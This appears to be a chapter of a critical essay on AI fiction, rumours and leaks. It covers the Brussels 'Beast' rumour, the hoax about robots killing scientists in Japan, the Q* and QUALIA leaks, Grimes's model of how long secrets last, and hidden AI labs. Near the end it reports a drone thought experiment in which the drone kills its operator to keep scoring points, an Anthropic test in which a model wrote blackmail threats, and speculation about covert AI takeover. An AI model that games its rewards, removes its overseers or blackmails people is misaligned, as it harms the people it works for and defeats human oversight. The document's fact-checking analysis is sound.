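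The film's central idea also came from an expert. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, had warned in a classified 1967 paper that networked computers could not keep information secret. When the screenwriters asked him whether a teenager could dial into NORAD's computer, he said that the system was closed, but that some officer always left a connection open to work from home at the weekend. The film therefore gave the president a warning that the government had received sixteen years earlier.

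NSDD-145 deals with only one of the dangers in WarGames, that somebody like David will break into a computer. The directive does not set out to prevent the other, that the military will give a computer the authority to launch missiles. Even the interest in computer security lapsed, Kaplan says, until about 1997, when a National Security Agency team used commercially available equipment to break into Defense Department networks in an exercise.

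### Biden's film night

The evidence for the second episode is much thinner. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, an Associated Press report, Boak and O'Brien (2023) mentioned that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", he "saw plenty more to worry about".

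Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried, and the rest of the report supports this. Biden's Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and in June he had met civil society groups in San Francisco, before the film reached cinemas in July. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien connect these fakes to the order's provisions on labelling and watermarking AI-generated material, but they don't connect the film to any part of the order.

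Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and quoted the same remark by Reed as support. The remark is evidence that the film added to Biden's worry, but not that it changed what he signed. An anecdote about a film night became an explanation of national policy without any new evidence, even though no source was dishonest.

### Fiction as a warning

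Stories can still be useful even if they rarely lead to laws. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar interviewed in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, describes science fiction as thought experiments about what might happen with AI, and thinks researchers should treat it as "an important dataset". Long before AI existed, Homer imagined golden women who helped the god Hephaestus at his forge, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", had artificial servants rise up against their masters.

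The novel *Colossus* is a good example of what Dillon means. In 1966, no computer could have done what Colossus does, yet readers could already discuss whether a government should build a machine it couldn't switch off. Discussing this early takes little effort, whereas a government that waited until the machine existed might already have made the decision. Fiction can also show why sensible people would make a dangerous choice. In *WarGames*, one failed drill is enough to explain why a general might want to take people out of the decision to launch. Eden criticizes *The Terminator* but agrees that some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI's risks.

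Dillon goes too far when she says that science fiction has already explored all the questions people now ask about AI. None of the three films shows the machine's makers worrying that training has given it a goal they can't detect, though that worry is central to the technical argument. A fictional thought experiment also shows at most that something could happen. Its author decides how it ends, so having many stories in which the machine wins doesn't make that outcome more likely.

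The choice of stories is also skewed. Beth Singler, who worked with Dillon on the Cambridge project, calls dystopia the big problem with AI in fiction. Their colleague Kanta Dihal points to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which are supposed to keep his fictional robots from harming people. If the laws worked perfectly, she says, "there would be no story". Similarly, Jones would have had little plot for *Colossus* if the president had tested the computer for ten years and kept a way to turn it off.

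Dihal finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page report by the US Navy referred to Asimov's laws. Eden notes that Asimov compared them to the safety features of ordinary tools, such as a circuit that cuts the power when current leaks. That comparison is a good reason to demand safeguards for AI. But Asimov's plots depended on the laws failing, so a navy should look elsewhere for the safeguards themselves.

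## The "Beast" computer in Brussels

For half a century, people have spread a rumour that a computer nicknamed the Beast stands in Brussels, at the headquarters of the Common Market (the trading bloc that later became the European Union), and will one day control everything that anyone buys or sells. The Beast dates from the same period as the computers in *Colossus* and *WarGames* and probably came from a film too, but people who watched those two films knew that the computers were made up. Panchenko followed the rumour from American radio preachers to Greek monasteries and post-Soviet protest groups.

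### Dr Eldeman's announcement

The best-known version resembles a news item. A "Dr. Hanrick Eldeman", chief analyst of the "Common Market Confederacy", reveals a plan to end world chaos. At a crisis meeting in early 1974, he shows leaders, advisers and scientists the Beast, a "self-programming" computer that fills three storeys of the administrative building and takes in data from more than a hundred sources. It will handle all the world's trade. Every person will get a number, tattooed invisibly by laser on the forehead or the back of the hand. Infrared scanners in shops will read the number at each purchase, replacing credit cards.

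The plot comes from chapter 13 of the Book of Revelation, in which a beast makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or the forehead. Nobody can buy or sell without it, and the number of the beast is 666. Eldeman's number accordingly has three groups of six digits, which a reader of Revelation would recognise as three sixes. An engineer would have had no reason to make the number so long, since ten digits would have been plenty for the world's population of about four billion in 1974.

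Only the word "self-programming" suggests artificial intelligence. The text doesn't explain the term, and the plan doesn't require intelligence, because an ordinary computer can assign numbers and record purchases. The plotters are human officials who use the computer as a tool. Some believers later dropped this distinction. The political scientist Michael Barkun, quoted in the online magazine ForkLog, writes that for some conspiracists "Antichrist and computer became virtually interchangeable".

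### A film, a radio station and a disputed author

Panchenko traces the standard version to the Southwest Radio Church, an evangelical broadcaster in Oklahoma City, and thinks its pastors David Webber and Noah Hutchings probably wrote it. In 1975 the station reported that the Beast would link the world's banks and, during the 1980s, gradually introduce new money and "a socialistic economic leveling". Colin Deal, another prophecy writer, told his readers about the three floors in Brussels the same year.

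Panchenko attributes the story's appeal to recent events. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria fought a war with Israel, and oil-exporting countries cut supplies to the states that supported Israel. The price of oil rose from $3 to $12 a barrel. On 6 November, the Common Market's foreign ministers met in Brussels and called on Israel to give up the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights. American evangelicals who studied prophecy already expected a final war over Israel, and one of their most famous authors, Hal Lindsey, had predicted that the European Community would become a new Roman Empire under the Antichrist. A crisis meeting in Brussels fitted these expectations. On 26 June 1974, a shop in Ohio sold the first item with a barcode, a pack of chewing gum.

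But the Beast seems to be older than the oil crisis and the barcode. *The Beast Computer of Brussels* (Clay, 2024) begins the computer's history with *The Rapture*, a fifty-minute 1972 film about the return of Christ produced by the Pentecostal preacher David Wilkerson. By Clay's description, the film features a gigantic computer in Brussels called the Beast, which controls world commerce by tracking everyone through numbers invisibly laser-tattooed "on the forehead or the back of the hand". The Eldeman text has the same name, the same city and almost the same words about the tattoo, so it is hard to believe that anyone invented it independently. Within months of the film's release, evangelical networks were reporting the computer as fact.

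If Clay is right, the oil crisis and the first barcoded chewing gum cannot have inspired the story, though they could have made an existing story look like news. Wilkerson may have added to the confusion with his 1973 book *The Vision*, which, Panchenko notes, reported messages from God and also predicted laser tattoos and a new economic order.

It is less clear who invented the computer for the film, though Joe Musser, a Christian novelist, is often credited. The fact-checking website TruthOrFiction gives the fullest account in *“The Beast,” a supercomputer in Belgium*. The magazine Christian Life printed the rumour as fact in August 1976. Three months later, Musser wrote to the magazine that he had made up the computer for a novel and for the screenplay of *The Rapture*, and that he had watched people pass it on as fact for three years. The website adds that the film's promoters had printed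 mock newspapers with convincing stories about the computer, and that only small print beside the copyright notice identified them as fiction.

Panchenko calls this a false trail because he could find no factual evidence for it. Clay's article makes it more credible, since the debunking names the right film and Musser's three years fit the date the rumour began. The mock newspapers would also explain why the Eldeman text sounds like a press report. They might even explain its date, because a newspaper printed in 1972 to advertise a film about the future could have been dated 1974. But somebody could equally have added the crisis meeting after the real crisis.

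The evidence about Musser is still second-hand. TruthOrFiction summarises his letter but does not reproduce it, and apparently gets the title of his novel wrong, calling it *Beyond a Pale Horse*. Musser did publish a paperback called *Behold a Pale Horse* in 1970, two years before the film. Its blurb describes a story about the climax of history in the Middle East, which doesn't settle whether a computer in Brussels appears in it. A copy of the novel would settle that, and the film's credits and the letters page of Christian Life from late 1976 would probably answer the remaining questions. There is good evidence that the Beast began as fiction, but Musser's part in it is not yet proven.

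### One machine, many enemies

The rumour continued to spread after Musser wrote to the magazine in 1976. Those who retold it kept the computer, the city and the numbers, but replaced the people behind them.

Mary Stewart Relfe, an evangelical writer in Montgomery, Alabama, repeated the Eldeman story several times in her 1981 bestseller *When Your Money Fails*. She feared international banking most, and expected debit cards to be the main way humanity would be economically enslaved. She also reported that the "little" Beast of Brussels was being replaced by a far bigger one in Luxembourg, due for completion in 1980.

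Relfe found the number 666 everywhere, including on floor tiles and shirt labels. The folklorist Jan Harold Brunvand, who had mentioned the Beast as an example of computer folklore, described her method in a column for the Deseret News. She saw significance in the six letters of "Apollo" and in the moon's gravity being a sixth of the earth's. Her candidate for the beast of Revelation was the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, because he had reopened the Suez Canal on a destroyer with 666 on its bow. The method can implicate almost anyone, because so many things contain a six. When Brunvand tried it on an anthology of English literature, he found the poet Walter Savage Landor, who has six letters in each of his names.

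Relfe also expected the Soviet Union to invade Israel, and she reprinted a Soviet stamp of armed horsemen as evidence. Even so, Pavel Vaulin, an émigré who taught Russian at the University of South Alabama, published a Russian translation of the opening of her book in his own journal in 1981 without naming the source. Another translation, signed "V. Tayson", circulated among Russian Baptists and among Old Believers, whose ancestors had broken with the Russian Orthodox Church in the seventeenth century. A handwritten copy was found in 1989 among the papers of an Old Believer from the Urals.

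Greece seems to have been a more important route. A Greek translation of Relfe's book appeared in the mid-1980s and became extremely popular in at least some monasteries on Mount Athos, a centre of Orthodox monastic life. In 1987 an Athos monk called Paisios, whom the Church made a saint in 2015, warned in a pamphlet that the computer in Brussels "has nearly swallowed up all the countries". He expected governments to introduce identity cards first. Television would then report that thieves were stealing them, and people would be offered an invisible laser mark as the perfect solution.

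Greek believers like Paisios feared a global dictatorship disguised as convenient cards. When Greece became the tenth member of the Common Market, American prophecy writers connected the ten states with the ten horns of the beast in Revelation. Greek activists later campaigned against the Schengen treaty on open borders, which their government signed in 1992, because they regarded the new identity cards as marks of the Antichrist. The Holy Synod in Resistance, a strict Orthodox church that had kept the old calendar, complained in *The Orthodox Church and Eschatological Frenzy* (2010) of the "indiscriminate importation" of American teaching about the end of the world into Greece.

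The writings of Paisios and other Athos elders helped the story spread rapidly in Russia in the early 1990s. Radical Orthodox groups there usually treated the Beast as part of a Western conspiracy against Russia and their faith, though some made it part of a Jewish conspiracy. In 1991 a Moscow journal printed a letter from Antoniy Chernov, a monk living in Britain, which combined the story of the Brussels computer with the claim that a Jewish false messiah had already been born in Israel. This reversed the rumour's original politics, because the American evangelicals who first spread it had generally supported Israel.

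### Barcodes and taxpayer numbers

These groups soon had a domestic policy to oppose, the Russian government's plan to give every citizen a tax identification number. Christianity Today's *For Many Russian Christians Bar Codes Signal Coming of the Antichrist* (2000) reports that the plan alarmed many Orthodox Christians, who feared that the numbers and barcodes were hostile to their faith.

Critics suggested that the three pairs of parallel lines in a standard barcode could represent 666. Each pair looks very much like one of the patterns for the digit six, but scanners don't read them as digits. The lines mark the beginning, middle and end of the code so that a scanner can read what lies between them, and their position is the same on every standard barcode.

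Christianity Today's *Russian Church Reassures Members Who Fear Codes Signify 'The Beast'* reports that the protesters also objected to a tax number "replacing" a citizen's name, which they saw as a first step towards control through chips in people's hands. People who don't believe in the Antichrist can also reasonably dislike being identified by a number in a government file. The protests were large enough to matter to the Church. Panchenko writes that the highest levels of the Moscow Patriarchate had to consider taxpayer numbers and, later, passports with electronic chips.

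The story of the computer has since become linked to vaccines. In the 2020s a Georgian Facebook account that usually spread anti-vaccine claims said the computer was at the European Commission, where staff were supposedly working on implanting chips in people. The post included a photograph of a building with 666 on the front. Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking site, identified the building as 666 Fifth Avenue, a New York office block that had by then changed its number to 660. Some Russian peasants had already refused vaccination in the nineteenth century because they believed it was the mark of the Antichrist.

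The rumour has kept spreading despite several failed predictions. The 1980s ended without the new money system that the Southwest Radio Church had announced, and the Common Market became the European Union. People who retold the rumour later could leave out the old date and link the computer to whatever card, code or injection had recently appeared.

### What a register can and cannot do

Eldeman's plan wrongly assumes that a list of everyone would give the plotters power over everyone. The Beast only stores numbers, whereas Colossus could launch missiles. To stop somebody buying bread, the plotters would need a government to abolish cash, bakers to install scanners and turn away customers without a number, and police to deal with people who traded anyway. They would first have to tattoo about four billion people. A central register would make some of these tasks easier, but people would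 still have to decide to do them and carry them out. The plan depends on officials, shopkeepers and police in every country cooperating, and the text gives no reason why they would all agree.

Readers of the technology forum Slashdot found the European part of the plan particularly hard to believe. Slashdot's *The Beast of Brussels* (2003) discusses an article by the journalist Andy McCue, who had traced the rumour to a work of fiction. One reader, who had worked with the European authorities for about ten years, joked that the computer was impossible because "several people would have had to have reached consensus to build the thing". The joke supports Popper's point that plots rarely succeed.

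The rumour has some basis in fact. States and banks were building larger databases while it circulated, and the taxpayer numbers and electronic passports were real. In McCue's article, Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International suggested that some smaller version of the computer may have existed. The Slashdot discussion contains no evidence of one, but two Belgians in it disagreed about the systems they knew.

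One forum commenter described a compulsory identity card, a health number in a national database, and a new database of mortgage holders. He wasn't worried, because the law allowed him to see his records and have mistakes corrected. The other objected to linking such records unnecessarily, because a search for suspicious patterns among enough people will inevitably flag innocent ones. In a country of ten million, a check that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag 10,000. Forum comments are weak evidence of how well Belgian law worked, but both men were discussing things an investigator could check, such as who can combine the records and what happens to someone flagged by mistake.

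How much power a register gives officials depends on the rules for using it. A tax number gives them little control over daily life if only the tax office uses it, but it could give them a great deal if every payment required it and an official could block it without a hearing. That would be true whether or not its digits added up to 18, and whether the records were kept in one building in Brussels or in a hundred offices that exchanged them.

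Paisios came closer to a realistic mechanism than the Eldeman text did. He expected each system's failures to be used to justify a more intrusive one, with stolen cards leading to marks on the body. Banks and phone makers have since offered fingerprints and face recognition partly as a remedy for stolen cards and passwords. Fraud costs banks money and customers dislike remembering passwords, so the companies didn't need a secret plan from Brussels to do this.

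## Leaks: the killed scientists in Japan and OpenAI's Q*

The Brussels rumour seemed credible because it cited Dr Eldeman, an official whom no reader could question. Leak narratives rely on an insider instead, and the teller usually explains why the insider has to stay anonymous. Real insiders often need anonymity too, because they risk losing their jobs and sometimes going to prison. Two stories about AI laboratories began with anonymous insiders. In the first, robots killed 29 scientists in Japan, but there is no evidence that any of it happened. The second, in which researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, warned their board about a dangerous discovery called Q*, was partly true.

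### The laboratory in Japan

In February 2018, Linda Moulton Howe, an American who writes books and makes television programmes about aliens, told an audience in Los Angeles that a former Marine who did contract work for the CIA and other intelligence agencies had phoned her on 26 August 2017. In her account, transcribed by the fact-checking website Snopes, four robots being developed for military use shot 29 people dead at a top Japanese robotics company. Workers switched off two of the robots and took a third apart, but the fourth began to repair itself and connected to a satellite to learn how to rebuild itself stronger. The caller told Howe that she would never hear about this in the news, because the company had too much to lose and the government wanted robot soldiers.

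Howe did not name the caller, the company or any of the dead. At another event she said the former Marine had not witnessed the killings and was passing on something he had come across at work, so her audience heard the story third-hand at best. She spent most of the Los Angeles talk on alien encounters and ended it by wondering whether humans are artificial intelligences created by aliens.

The caller's remark about the news would explain why nobody can find any coverage. But while a company might conceal how 29 people died, it would have much more trouble concealing that they were dead, because they would have had families, colleagues and unfinished research. Snopes found no reports that dozens of Japanese scientists had died or disappeared. The account of the fourth robot is no more convincing, because instructions from a satellite would not give a damaged robot spare parts or a working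 arm to fit them.

Truth or Fiction, another fact-checking site, traced most versions to a video that a conspiracy channel posted in April 2018. Earlier that month, AI researchers from nearly 30 countries had begun a boycott of a South Korean university over its work with a defence company, which they feared could lead to "killer robots". The boycott may have drawn viewers to the video, and it may be why some versions put the massacre in South Korea. It can't have inspired Howe's talk, which took place in February.

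In December 2018 the story spread through screenshots, with no link to an article that readers could check. One post added warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had been talking about AI in general. A satirical website then published a version in which the survivor, Dexter, hides his laboratory from everyone in his family except Dee-Dee. Dexter and Dee-Dee are the main characters of the children's cartoon *Dexter's Laboratory*. Josh Katzowitz of the Daily Dot reported that a clip of Howe's talk had more than 5.6 million views on Twitter.

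Later versions changed the date and the plot. Malashenko (2022), in *Fact Check*, examined an Instagram post that dated the killings to 28 August 2022 and illustrated them with old footage of two robots, neither of them made in Japan. A German version found by the fact-checking site Mimikama turned Howe's account of a malfunction into a story of revenge, in which the robot repairs itself and then the other three before they kill the scientists. Reuters' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists in Japan* (2023) rejects both the Japanese and South Korean versions. Soon afterwards, PolitiFact checked the clip again, this time alongside a computer-generated video of a robot attacking people.

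In five years of retelling, nobody added the name of a victim or a company, and only the parts that anyone could invent kept changing. News of a real disaster, by contrast, usually becomes more detailed as relatives, investigators and reporters find things out.

*Hidden for a Reason*, an anonymous blog post from 2026, is a newer example with the same elements. It describes a video that supposedly circulated in early 2024, in which a distorted voice explains that researchers had taught a system to improve itself. The author claims that collectors copied the video before it vanished within days, but provides no copy. Several unnamed AI professionals supposedly found the laboratory realistic and refused to comment publicly, and a former engineer associated with Google DeepMind, also unnamed, adds a worried remark. The post uses a real technical term, recursive self-improvement, for a process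 in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Researchers do discuss this process, but their discussions aren't evidence that the video exists. The author eventually concedes that the video may be fictional, then suggests that it was released to test whether viewers would dismiss it, so that the real story could stay hidden. By that reasoning, even a reader's disbelief helps the cover-up. Advertisements for videos about blackouts and home invasions interrupt the text.

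### The letter to OpenAI's board

The Q* story began when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and nobody outside the company knew what he had done. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) gave a possible reason for the firing. Two anonymous sources said that several researchers had written to the board beforehand, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. They described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances, which included concerns about selling advances before anyone understood the consequences. One source said that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star",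 might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Given vast computing resources, the new model had solved some maths problems at the level of schoolchildren.

The model's results in school mathematics made researchers optimistic, and raised fears for humanity, because of where the method might lead. Language models at the time wrote by predicting the next word and could give several different answers to the same question. Most mathematical problems have one right answer, so a model that found it reliably might be doing something closer to reasoning, which could eventually be useful in scientific research.

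Reuters acknowledged that its journalists had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The researchers who supposedly wrote the letter did not respond, and the sources did not specify what danger it described. The strongest corroboration came from one source, who said that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff from Mira Murati, a senior executive, after Reuters contacted the company. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying that Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

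Other anonymous sources soon contradicted the report. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* quotes a source of The Verge, who said that the board never received such a letter and that it therefore played no part in the firing. In The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking agreed and added that it wasn't clear anyone had written one. Both sides could be partly right if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the board. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the sources on both sides stayed anonymous and none of them produced a document.

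There is better evidence about why the board acted. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to employees the day after the firing that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety or security practices. This was before the Reuters story appeared, so he can't have been rebutting it. Lightcap was not on the board and may not have known all its reasons. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, and blamed a loss of trust between the board and Altman.

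The story grew as other outlets repeated it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* cites Reuters as reporting that Murati told staff the letter had led to Altman's dismissal. It adds that the board reportedly fired him to stop him from releasing the model. Reuters had reported neither claim. It had described the letter as one of several grievances, but the IBTimes article presented the firing as a last-minute rescue of humanity, even though its own headline cast doubt on the letter.

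### The QUALIA document

Within hours of the first press reports about Q*, an anonymous user posted on the message board 4chan what looked like a partly blacked-out letter from an insider, which became known as the QUALIA document. Its claims went far beyond what Reuters had published. Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* took it to mean that Q* had developed new mathematics to break encryption and had suggested changes to its own design, a possible first step towards runaway self-improvement.

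WinBuzzer (2023) reported that most people thought the QUALIA letter was the work of a troll, but said it could be real because Llama, a language model made by Meta, had leaked on the same site. The people who leaked Llama posted the model itself, which others could download and run, while the letter came with nothing that others could test. Its main claim was that the AES-192 cipher, a standard method of encryption, could be broken. Anyone able to do this could have proved it by decrypting a message that a sceptic had encrypted, but the anonymous author never offered to.

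Some readers found the letter persuasive because it mentioned Tundra, an obscure project in which students had worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA) on codebreaking. They doubted that a prankster would have known about it, but documents about Tundra had been public since 2014. They also argued that nobody could have forged such an expert letter in the few hours since the name Q* had become public.

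That argument is weaker now that forgers can use AI. In January 2026, a supposed software engineer sent the journalist Casey Newton an employee badge and an 18-page technical paper to back up a popular Reddit post accusing a food-delivery app of exploiting desperate drivers. Both were fake. Newton writes in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that AI can now produce such a paper within minutes and a badge within seconds.

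Altman accidentally made the QUALIA letter look more credible. The Decoder reported that when an interviewer from The Verge asked him about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. His answer was good evidence that the project existed, since he could easily have denied it. Confirming the true part of a story can also help a forger who has attached a false document to it. A writer at Turing Church wondered whether Altman meant the letter on 4chan, but he probably meant the press reports, because the question was about Q* and The Verge had covered those reports.

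### What became of Q*

In September 2024, ten months after Q* made headlines as a supposed threat to humanity, OpenAI released o1 to customers. Press reports identified the model as a product of the work once known as Q*. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and was far better at mathematics than the company's earlier models. Reuters' source had been right that a modest result with school math problems could matter a great deal.

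The release counts against the claim that OpenAI had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. WinBuzzer mentions an anonymous X user called Jimmy Apples, who had a reputation for accurate predictions and wrote in September 2023 that AGI had been "achieved internally". OpenAI defined AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, and the model it released a year later did not come close to that. The release doesn't prove that the worried researchers, if they existed, were wrong. They may have feared what the method would make possible later, and developers have since built much more capable systems that reason in a similar way.

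| Claim | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Confirmed | Several outlets reported it, and Altman called the news a leak |
| Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems | Supported | Anonymous sources described it, and o1 later did much harder mathematics |
| Researchers wrote a warning letter | Never shown | Two anonymous sources described a letter that nobody has published |
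| The board received the letter | Denied | Sources of The Verge and The Messenger contradicted Reuters' sources |
| The board fired Altman over safety | Denied | Lightcap ruled it out before the Q* story appeared |
| Q* broke encryption and redesigned itself | Never shown | The only source is the anonymous QUALIA letter |

### How many people can keep a secret

The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly this happens. His formula for the probability *L* that insiders have exposed a secret after *t* years is:

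L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. φ is then the chance that at least one of them does so that year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's mass surveillance of internet users in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, exposed the bureau's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders for six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure, but the FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives about 245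 in a million. He used the lowest rate in his main calculations to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret.

With 5,000 insiders at the lowest rate, φ is about 0.02, and the formula gives a 10% chance of exposure within five years. With 500,000 insiders, φ rises to 0.87 and the chance of exposure rises to 99%. Grimes applied the same method to the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He counted all 411,000 of the agency's workers in 1965 as conspirators and found a 95% chance that one of them would have exposed the hoax in less than four years.

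| People who know | Exposed within five years, at 4 leaks per million people a year | Exposed within five years, at 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 500,000 | 99% | 99% |

In the original paper, Grimes mistakenly multiplied the yearly leak rate by the number of years, which works only if the rate stays the same. When he modelled conspirators who gradually died, the probability of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the changing rate over time. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

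A smaller problem affects the results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula allows at most one expected leak a year. Even if a billion people knew a secret, the formula would give it a 5% chance of lasting three years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) counted in weeks instead of years, so the limit became one expected leak a week. He found a 95% chance that a plot involving about 890,000 drug-company employees would come out within 45 weeks. With almost the same leak rate, the yearly formula would have taken about three years to reach 95%. The yearly limit hardly affects the result for 5,000 people, and it makes the 99% for 500,000 people slightly too low.

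A more serious criticism is that Grimes's data include only conspiracies that somebody exposed. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares him to someone who claims never to have seen a convincing toupee, having noticed only the bad ones. Including secrets that nobody ever revealed would lower the leak rate, but there is no way to count them. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias and thought his other assumptions more than made up for it.

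Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. He thinks a few hundred people might have been enough to fake the moon landings. That would greatly lower the chance of exposure, but the same correction applies to the cases Grimes used to estimate his leak rate. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about the surveillance, the leak rate per insider was about 100 times higher than he estimated. A smaller moon conspiracy would then have had fewer members, each more likely to leak. Hagen's objection still makes the model hard to apply, because nobody knows how many insiders to count in either case.

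Hagen also points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also got little attention. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone acted. Snowden succeeded because he had documents that proved what he said. A whistleblower who is telling the truth but has no proof can therefore look much like Howe's anonymous Marine, and listeners who ignore both will sometimes ignore a true claim.

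These objections make Grimes's percentages unreliable, but secrets are still harder to keep when many people must stay silent for many years. The Q* reports suggest that AI laboratories may leak faster than Grimes's lowest rate, since OpenAI had well under 1,000 employees when reporters heard about the project. That evidence is weak, however, because people only hear about the secrets that get out.

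### What AI laboratories can hide

A laboratory doesn't need to keep a model secret for long. Even at the FBI rate, a secret shared by 1,000 employees has about an 80% chance of lasting a year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent some of the following months testing it, and released it in March 2023. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about methods that competitors could copy. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a laboratory has a better model than the one it sells, but not to assume that the hidden model can do anything one imagines.

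Companies can also delay bad news. In early 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The company told its employees that April, but the public found out only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. Hundreds of people had kept the incident largely to themselves for more than a year, and this didn't require a plot to take over the world. Rules requiring companies to report serious incidents promptly would be more useful here than waiting for leaks.

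The equipment is much harder to hide. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. Its owner needs land, a grid connection and cooling equipment, and the buildings are visible from the air. It is also known to suppliers, builders and local officials who have never signed a confidentiality agreement with the laboratory. An investigator can use these traces to estimate how much computing power a company has, but not to determine which model is running or what it can do.

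An AI that already secretly controlled banks, ministries and armies would leave far more evidence, because people in all of them would receive its orders, see its payments or notice that their own decisions had no effect. Most stories of this kind also assume that many officials and engineers know the truth and stay silent for decades. Grimes's model is strong evidence against that version, even with generous allowance for the model's faults.

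It is less useful against a version in which almost nobody knows. Some people could carry out instructions without realising who had issued them, and AI could eventually do work that now requires human accomplices, as in the argument about AI-enabled coups. An AI system that replaced 5,000 employees would also remove 5,000 possible whistleblowers, so an investigator would have to rely less on someone talking and more on bank records, computer logs and electricity bills.

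## Tests and thought experiments retold as revolts

Some takeover stories have public sources that anyone could compare with the news coverage. An Air Force colonel's talk, a Facebook research paper and a safety report from the AI company Anthropic all led to news of machines turning on people. Nobody had run the test the colonel described. Facebook's chatbots did drift away from English, but no engineers panicked. Anthropic's model did write blackmail threats, but to a fictional engineer.

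### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on the future of air combat. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) put his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's own account of the event.

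Hamilton had helped develop a system that saves F-16 pilots by taking over the controls, but he warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach its goals. As an example, he described training a drone to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator gave or refused permission for each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so each refusal meant fewer points. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

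Hamilton said this had happened "in simulation". The headline of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* continued "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission" and did not mention a simulation. PolitiFact's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) fact-checked an Instagram video that claimed a drone in training "had a mind of its own".

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a correction that the Society added to its website on 2 June. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. In Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, but he added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it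 to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story had therefore changed twice, first when Hamilton presented a thought experiment as a simulated test, and again when headline writers left out that it was simulated. Checking the Society's original report would have corrected only the second change, because it quoted Hamilton saying the simulated test had taken place. Full Fact notes that several defence and AI experts nevertheless told the BBC they were very sceptical of the first reports. Full Fact could not rule out that the Air Force or its partners had run such a simulation, and it did not find out who devised the thought experiment, but Hamilton was the only source for the claim and he withdrew it.

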